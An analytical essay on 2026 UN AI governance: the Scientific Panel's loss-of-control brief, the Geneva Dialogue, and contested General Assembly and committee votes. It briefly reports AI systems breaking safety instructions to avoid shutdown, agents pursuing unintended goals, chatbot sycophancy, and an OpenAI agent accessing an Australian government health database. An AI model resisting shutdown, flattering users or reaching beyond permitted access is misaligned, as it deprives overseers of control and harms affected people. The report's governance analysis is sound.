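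These readings call for different responses. Better security practice would solve much of the problem if the first reading were a complete explanation. If the second is right, a safeguard that works today could fail once agents understand it and can plan around it. The Panel considers both relevant. According to Bengio, loss of control requires a misaligned goal (one that the developers did not intend), the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it, and in this case all three were present outside a laboratory. The preliminary report had relied more on laboratory evidence, such as experiments in which AI systems broke safety instructions to avoid a shutdown.

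The Panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also does not take the uncertainty as a sign that these systems will remain controllable. It finds that stopping one incident gives no assurance about more capable agents. Qinghua Lu, a member from Australia, pointed to incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards in aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, but warned that these practices may not be enough.

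The Panel also suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. At the UN, collective security is mainly the Security Council's responsibility, while the Panel is limited to non-military AI. A failure that begins in a company's test and crosses a border does not fit clearly within either body's remit.

The brief is the first real test of the early warning that the Advisory Body proposed instead of an international agency. The Panel responded within months, though it had no power to demand data from the company involved. But its warning came after the event, and governments are not required to respond to it.

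### Criticism of the Panel

Eryk Salvaggio, an artist and writer on AI, objects that the Panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who build it. The Panel describes AI systems as "machine systems that, broadly speaking, perceive, learn and act". That wording attributes every action to the machine, so readers can lose sight of the companies that choose the training data, set the goals and decide when to release a product.

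The best reply to Salvaggio is in the rest of the report, where the Panel writes that decisions about training data, safeguards and release are made largely inside private firms. It also describes AI persuasion as "engineered, not inevitable" and traces harm mainly to choices about design and deployment. Salvaggio's point still holds for some passages. For instance, the Panel writes that "AI chatbots have developed sycophancy" to prolong conversations, without mentioning the companies that train them and profit from longer use. The Panel could have improved its definition by adding one sentence.

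Tony Oweke, another commentator, worries about balancing scientific independence with political legitimacy. Governments may ignore scientific work they have no part in, but scientists who depend on governments may avoid unwelcome findings. The Panel answers that its members serve in a personal capacity and that its findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". According to the same press release, the UN staff who support the Panel do not direct its scientific work. The Panel's legitimacy rests on the Assembly's appointment of its members and on their range of nationalities. According to Mila, the research institute that Bengio founded, the Co-Chairs described the report as a common baseline for governments everywhere, including those of countries that do not develop AI.

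This answers the worry about censorship better than the worry about influence. The Panel writes that Guterres's proposed Global Fund for AI "may help", and that a UN-based platform is a promising place for talks between AI developers, governments and scientists. Both suggestions are reasonable, but they favour the UN, which provides the Panel's secretariat, and the Panel offers little evidence that either would work better than the alternatives. The September brief is stronger evidence of independence than any statement of principle, because it dealt with a named American company's agents.

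### The Geneva Dialogue

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Its Co-Chairs were Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. More than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states took part, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars on an international law blog. But the Co-Chairs' own summary lists more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

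Even on the lower count, the Dialogue was attended by most of the 118 countries that the Advisory Body had found were in none of seven leading AI initiatives. Days earlier, the Panel had repeated that number, citing the UN's trade and development agency, and described the countries as "not engaged in major AI governance discussions". If attendance counts as engagement, the number was out of date by 7 July.

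The organisers grouped the seven themes of resolution 79/325 into four clusters, which Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* matches to the resolution:

- opportunities and the wider implications of AI
- AI divides, including capacity-building and open-source AI
- safe, secure and trustworthy AI, together with the compatibility of different rules
- human rights, transparency, accountability and human oversight

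The first Co-Chairs had to design the clusters carefully to keep the support of all member states, according to *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), a commentary from the Center on International Cooperation, a research centre at New York University.

López and Tammsaar released their 18-page summary on 8 September. They saw four areas of emerging agreement, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces. The first is that AI holds promise for development if countries weigh its risks and build capacity. The second is that gaps in computing power, data and skills still determine which countries can benefit. The third is that human rights, and the protection of children in particular, must be considered throughout the life of an AI system. The fourth is that no government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

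Few governments would dispute any of this, but they did not negotiate the summary, so none had to accept it. Global Partners Digital notes that the lack of negotiation reduces the summary's political weight. It also allowed the Co-Chairs to be candid in acknowledging that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". Those are most of the issues states would have to settle before they could write common rules.

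Child protection stood out among the recurring themes, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). Guterres told the opening session that any future agreement must put safety first, especially children's safety. Child protection is a promising subject for an early agreement because governments that disagree about surveillance or free speech can still agree to act against AI-generated images of child abuse.

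### Human rights and access to technology

National and group statements differed more than the Co-Chairs' third area of convergence suggests. EJIL: Talk! found no mention of human rights, dignity or freedom in the statement of the Group of 77 and China. It also found no reference to human rights in the statements of Türkiye, Japan or the Group of Friends on AI capacity-building, which China and Zambia started in 2024. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay called for human-centric AI "grounded in international human rights law". The scholars conclude that jurisdictions disagree on the need for a global approach based on human rights.

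A government's silence on a topic is weak evidence that it is opposed, though. Uruguay belongs to the Group of 77, so at least one member held a view that the group's statement left out. Japan was among the first sponsors of resolution 78/265, which has the firmest human rights language of the Assembly's early AI texts. A short speech mostly shows what a government wants to emphasise, and a bloc of well over a hundred states tends to emphasise what all its members want, which for the Group of 77 has long been development.

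In October a civil society coalition of 80 organisations, academics and other experts endorsed the Association for Progressive Communications' *MAP-AI Open Letter*, which asks governments to put human rights at the centre of AI governance.

All sides raised access to technology. EJIL: Talk! identifies universal access, along with the capacity to set conditions on it, as the one recurring theme that could produce commitments. According to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations, one speaker in Geneva said that 5G networks cover 70% of people in Asia and the Pacific but 12% in Africa, and that Africa attracted 3% of global investment in data centres in 2024. The speaker proposed a minimum set of compatible terms, risk categories, testing and incident reports, which each country would introduce as its institutions allowed.

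Governments that agree on access may not mean the same thing by it. It can mean cheaper use of American or Chinese models, or having the chips, data and expertise to build their own. The Panel's finding that access alone brings little influence supports the second meaning, but that kind of access costs far more, and the Geneva meeting produced no pledge on it. The legal scholars also found very little in the statements about where states could deal with AI as a risk to peace or security. This is partly because the Dialogue is limited to non-military matters.

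### Preparing for New York

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The President of the General Assembly appointed its Co-Chairs on 16 October 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. They are Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of the Republic of Korea, their countries' ambassadors to the UN.

Williams and Cha have a harder task than López and Tammsaar, who could finish by describing what others had said. They must lead the consultations on common understandings in time for the high-level review of the Compact in September 2027, about eleven months after their appointment. The Center on International Cooperation says that universal membership gives the process its legitimacy but also makes it hard to get beyond the lowest common denominator.

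Capacity-building and child protection are the obvious starting points because nearly every group already supports them in some form. Control over AI agents is a harder subject. The Panel's brief warned that existing safeguards might not work on more capable agents, but it came out two months after the Geneva meeting and two weeks after the Co-Chairs' summary, so neither took account of it. Rebecca Finlay, who had co-led the Geneva discussion on safe and secure AI, was more confident. On the day the brief appeared, she wrote in *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026) that the roadmap for addressing AI's risks was "already in our hands". The Panel's next annual report is due in time for the New York meeting, which will be governments' first chance at a Dialogue to decide whether to include the brief's warning among their shared priorities.

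## Why did UN decisions on AI begin to be put to a vote?

The Assembly adopted resolutions 78/265, 78/311 and 79/325 without a vote, but a single state can force one. On 12 February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the Panel's 40 members and lost by 117 to 2. The vote in November on a Russian draft about the Panel and the Dialogue was much closer, at 79 to 57, and many of the states that opposed the draft had welcomed the Panel in February.

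### The vote on the Panel's members

The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. She also said the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that "authoritarian regimes" might influence, and complained of the "non-transparent way" the UN had chosen the Panel's members, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

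The charge of overreach seems inconsistent with the Panel's terms, which do not allow it to prescribe policy or demand data. The UN Charter also allows the Assembly to study and recommend cooperation on economic and social matters, and the United States used the Assembly this way in 2024.

Lovelace's complaint about transparency had more substance. Guterres said that two UN agencies and the UN's digital technology office had reviewed the candidates, but resolution 79/325 gave governments no choice among them and allowed declarations of interest to stay private. The list did include two Americans, Vipin Kumar of the University of Minnesota and Martha Palmer, a retired linguist from the University of Colorado.

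Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting no. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 of the 193 members cast no vote. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

Ukraine objected to one of the Panel's members rather than to the UN's mandate. Its delegate supported the Panel, and Ukraine had joined the European Union's statement welcoming it, but he opposed the inclusion of Andrei Neznamov, a Russian specialist in AI regulation whom Moscow had nominated. The delegate said that Neznamov had close links to Russian institutions, including a management role at a leading state-owned bank, and saw a potential conflict of interest. Because the Assembly voted on the list as a whole, Ukraine could not reject Neznamov without also rejecting the other 39 members.

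Uruguay's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted "that a vote has been called on such an important matter". She said developing countries needed a fair part in shaping how the world governs AI. Paraguay belongs to the group but voted against its position. Spain's delegate, who also spoke for Costa Rica, answered the American argument about sovereignty more directly. He said AI creates an interdependence that "demands governance frameworks that no State can build by itself".

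Britain gave conditional support. Its delegate urged the Panel's members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those rules. China's delegate wanted the Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue".

The vote did not delay the Panel. The United States also did not object to every UN appointment. At the start of the same meeting, the Assembly had appointed an American, Paul Hanna, to the Joint Inspection Unit, a UN oversight body, without a vote.

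### How American policy changed

In March 2024 Thomas-Greenfield asked the Assembly to use AI to "advance shared priorities around sustainable development", Mishra reported. The title of 78/265 also refers to sustainable development. In December 2025, with Donald Trump back in the White House, an American diplomat told the Assembly that the Sustainable Development Goals promoted "soft global governance inconsistent with national sovereignty". The diplomat was explaining a vote against a resolution on the 1986 Chornobyl nuclear disaster, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *UN General Assembly adopts resolution on Chornobyl* (2025). The same reasoning would have required the United States to oppose 78/265, its own resolution on AI.

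The United States did not immediately apply its new policy to the UN's AI texts. The UN press release on the adoption of 79/325 in August 2025 records no American reservation about the resolution, although it summarises only some of the speeches. But the American delegate argued that morning that another text, on cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, distracted the UN from its "core mission" of peace and security. Six months later, Lovelace used much the same argument against the Panel.

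The Assembly also holds recorded votes on its resolutions on military AI. The United States supported a general resolution on the subject in 2024 but opposed its successor in November 2025. The American delegation said that the new text risked "creating a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). In the Second Committee that autumn, only Argentina and the United States voted against a draft on information technology for sustainable development, according to the UN General Assembly's voting record.

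AI was one of many subjects put to a vote. In late November 2026 the Second Committee took up 12 drafts on development in one batch and voted on nine of them. The United States opposed several, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves 12 draft resolutions on development* (2026). The committee voted on 12 of the 13 texts in the next batch, which included the Russian draft on AI, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The United States could not support one of them, on sand and dust storms, because it mentioned meetings in Tehran.

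A recorded vote in that committee therefore no longer shows that a text is unusually divisive. The margin is a better measure of division. The draft on sand and dust storms passed by 179 to 3, while 57 states voted against Russia's draft on AI, and American hostility to the UN cannot explain most of those 57 votes.

### What Russia proposed

Russia's co-sponsors for the new draft were Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua, according to *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. All but Burkina Faso had also co-sponsored Russia's failed amendment to the Pact for the Future two years earlier.

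The draft has 13 paragraphs and leaves out military AI. The Russian mission said it was meant to let governments review the first yearly cycle of the Panel and the Dialogue and confirm their support for both. *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), by the Russian legal news agency RAPSI, adds that the draft affirms a central coordinating role for the UN in the global discussion of AI. The draft also calls for technology transfer, cultural and linguistic diversity, stronger "digital sovereignty" and a narrower digital divide.

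The mission exaggerated when it said that these provisions had come together in a single text for the first time, since technology transfer, capacity-building and the digital divide were already the substance of 78/311. The draft also states that human rights "must be respected, protected and promoted" throughout the life of an AI system, which closely follows paragraph 5 of the American resolution. "Digital sovereignty" is more open to dispute, because it can mean a country's wish for its own data centres and models, or a government's wish to control what its citizens see online.

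The committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes dates the vote to 25 November, but Kommersant published the result when it was still the evening of 24 November in New York. EconoTimes, citing a UN press release, reports 47 abstentions, while both Russian outlets report 42. EconoTimes also gives 47 abstentions for a trade draft in the same batch, so it may have repeated a number by mistake. The difference does not affect the result, because abstentions do not count towards a majority.

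China's vote is also uncertain. Mills (2026), in *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*, links the result to the "Xiong'an Vision", a Chinese policy document from October that favours UN-centred regulation of AI and more open-source cooperation. That policy makes a yes vote likely but does not confirm it. China was not a co-sponsor, and neither EconoTimes nor the two Russian outlets report how it voted.

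### The case against the draft, and Russia's answer

The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. This probably referred to open-source AI, because Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said critics had complained that the draft emphasised open source too much. The Dialogue's themes already include open source, so the dispute was about how much to emphasise it.

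Ireland's delegate, speaking for the European Union, said that the draft departed from an earlier commitment. The EU also saw it as an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before governments had discussed the substance. The 2027 review of the Compact fits that description. States are supposed to negotiate their common understandings first and then use them as "an input to the high-level review", according to resolution 79/325, as quoted in CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*. A resolution passed by majority in 2026 would give its supporters agreed wording to cite before those talks had properly begun.

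The scope of the review is in dispute. In *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South*, Schoemaker (2026) warns that a procedural decision about scope, which "almost nobody is watching", could determine the UN's role in governing technology. He fears that developing countries would lose their say. His argument gives the EU a reason to protect the process, but it also helps explain why developing countries might want their priorities in writing early.

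Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. Britain said the vote itself proved that the text lacked consensus. Japan, Norway, Paraguay and Switzerland also voted against the text.

Russia denied that the draft created duplicate processes. Chumakov said that during the negotiations his delegation had dealt with complaints about parallel talks, the emphasis on open source, and selective quotation from the Co-Chairs' summary of the Geneva Dialogue. The last complaint has substance because governments never negotiated that summary, so quoting parts of it in a resolution would give those parts an approval they had not received. Chumakov said Russia had removed the most problematic passages and did not want to split the consensus on AI.

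He gave a less charitable explanation for the votes against, saying that some states did not want a text that put help for developing countries first or expressed concern about a few companies and countries controlling the technology. He accused Western governments of using "various tricks" to delay important decisions. Cuba argued, without making that accusation, that developing countries need a real part in creating AI and writing its rules.

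The votes of developing countries do not fit Chumakov's explanation well. Zambia, which together with China leads the Group of Friends on AI capacity-building, abstained. Its delegate pointed out that nobody had secured the money poorer countries would need to participate meaningfully in the New York Dialogue. Mexico voted yes but called on states to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the Panel and the Dialogue, which is close to what the opponents were asking for. The Group of 77 and China has well over a hundred members, so dozens of developing countries did not support the draft, even if every yes vote came from within the group.

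The full Assembly was due to take up the text in December. The same 193 states can vote in both the committee and the Assembly, so the outcome would change only if many of them voted differently or stayed away.

### Two different minorities

In February the United States opposed the UN bodies themselves and was almost alone. In November dozens of governments voted with it, but most of those that explained their votes were defending the existing arrangements against what they saw as an attempt to steer them. Australia, Canada, Norway, Switzerland and the EU had all joined the February statement welcoming the Panel. Russia presented its draft as support for the Panel and the Dialogue. The 57 votes therefore do not show general opposition to a UN role in AI, which most of these governments supported.

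The two bodies get their mandate from resolution 79/325, so they do not depend on the Russian draft. The talks on common understandings are more likely to suffer. Governments make concessions in such talks partly because they expect everyone to accept the result, and a group that can win a majority for its own text has less reason to compromise.

### The Security Council and the deal between Washington and Beijing

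On 23 September 2026, two days after the Panel published its brief on loss of control, the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France held the Council's presidency, and its foreign minister chaired the meeting. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), France argued that AI makes expertise in cyberattacks and in biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain. On that reasoning, civilian AI models can fall within the Council's remit.

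Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The Center describes the American and Chinese positions as opposites. Seven months earlier, Lovelace had told the UN to return to peace and security. The meeting exposed a weakness in her argument, because the United States still resisted any move towards common rules when France raised AI as a peace and security question.

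Unlike the General Assembly, the Security Council can make decisions that legally bind states. But the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain can each veto its decisions, so it cannot impose rules on AI that the United States or China rejects.

The two governments have meanwhile reached what the Center calls a narrow deal on AI incidents. The deal is hard to reconcile with Lovelace's warning about authoritarian regimes and her statement that the administration would work with "like-minded nations". It makes more sense if the United States prefers bilateral deals to Assembly votes, since it must consent to every term of a bilateral deal but has only one of 193 votes in the Assembly.

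Other countries have no say in the deal between Washington and Beijing, even when an American company's AI affects them. On the day of the Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had gained access to an Australian government database of health statistics.
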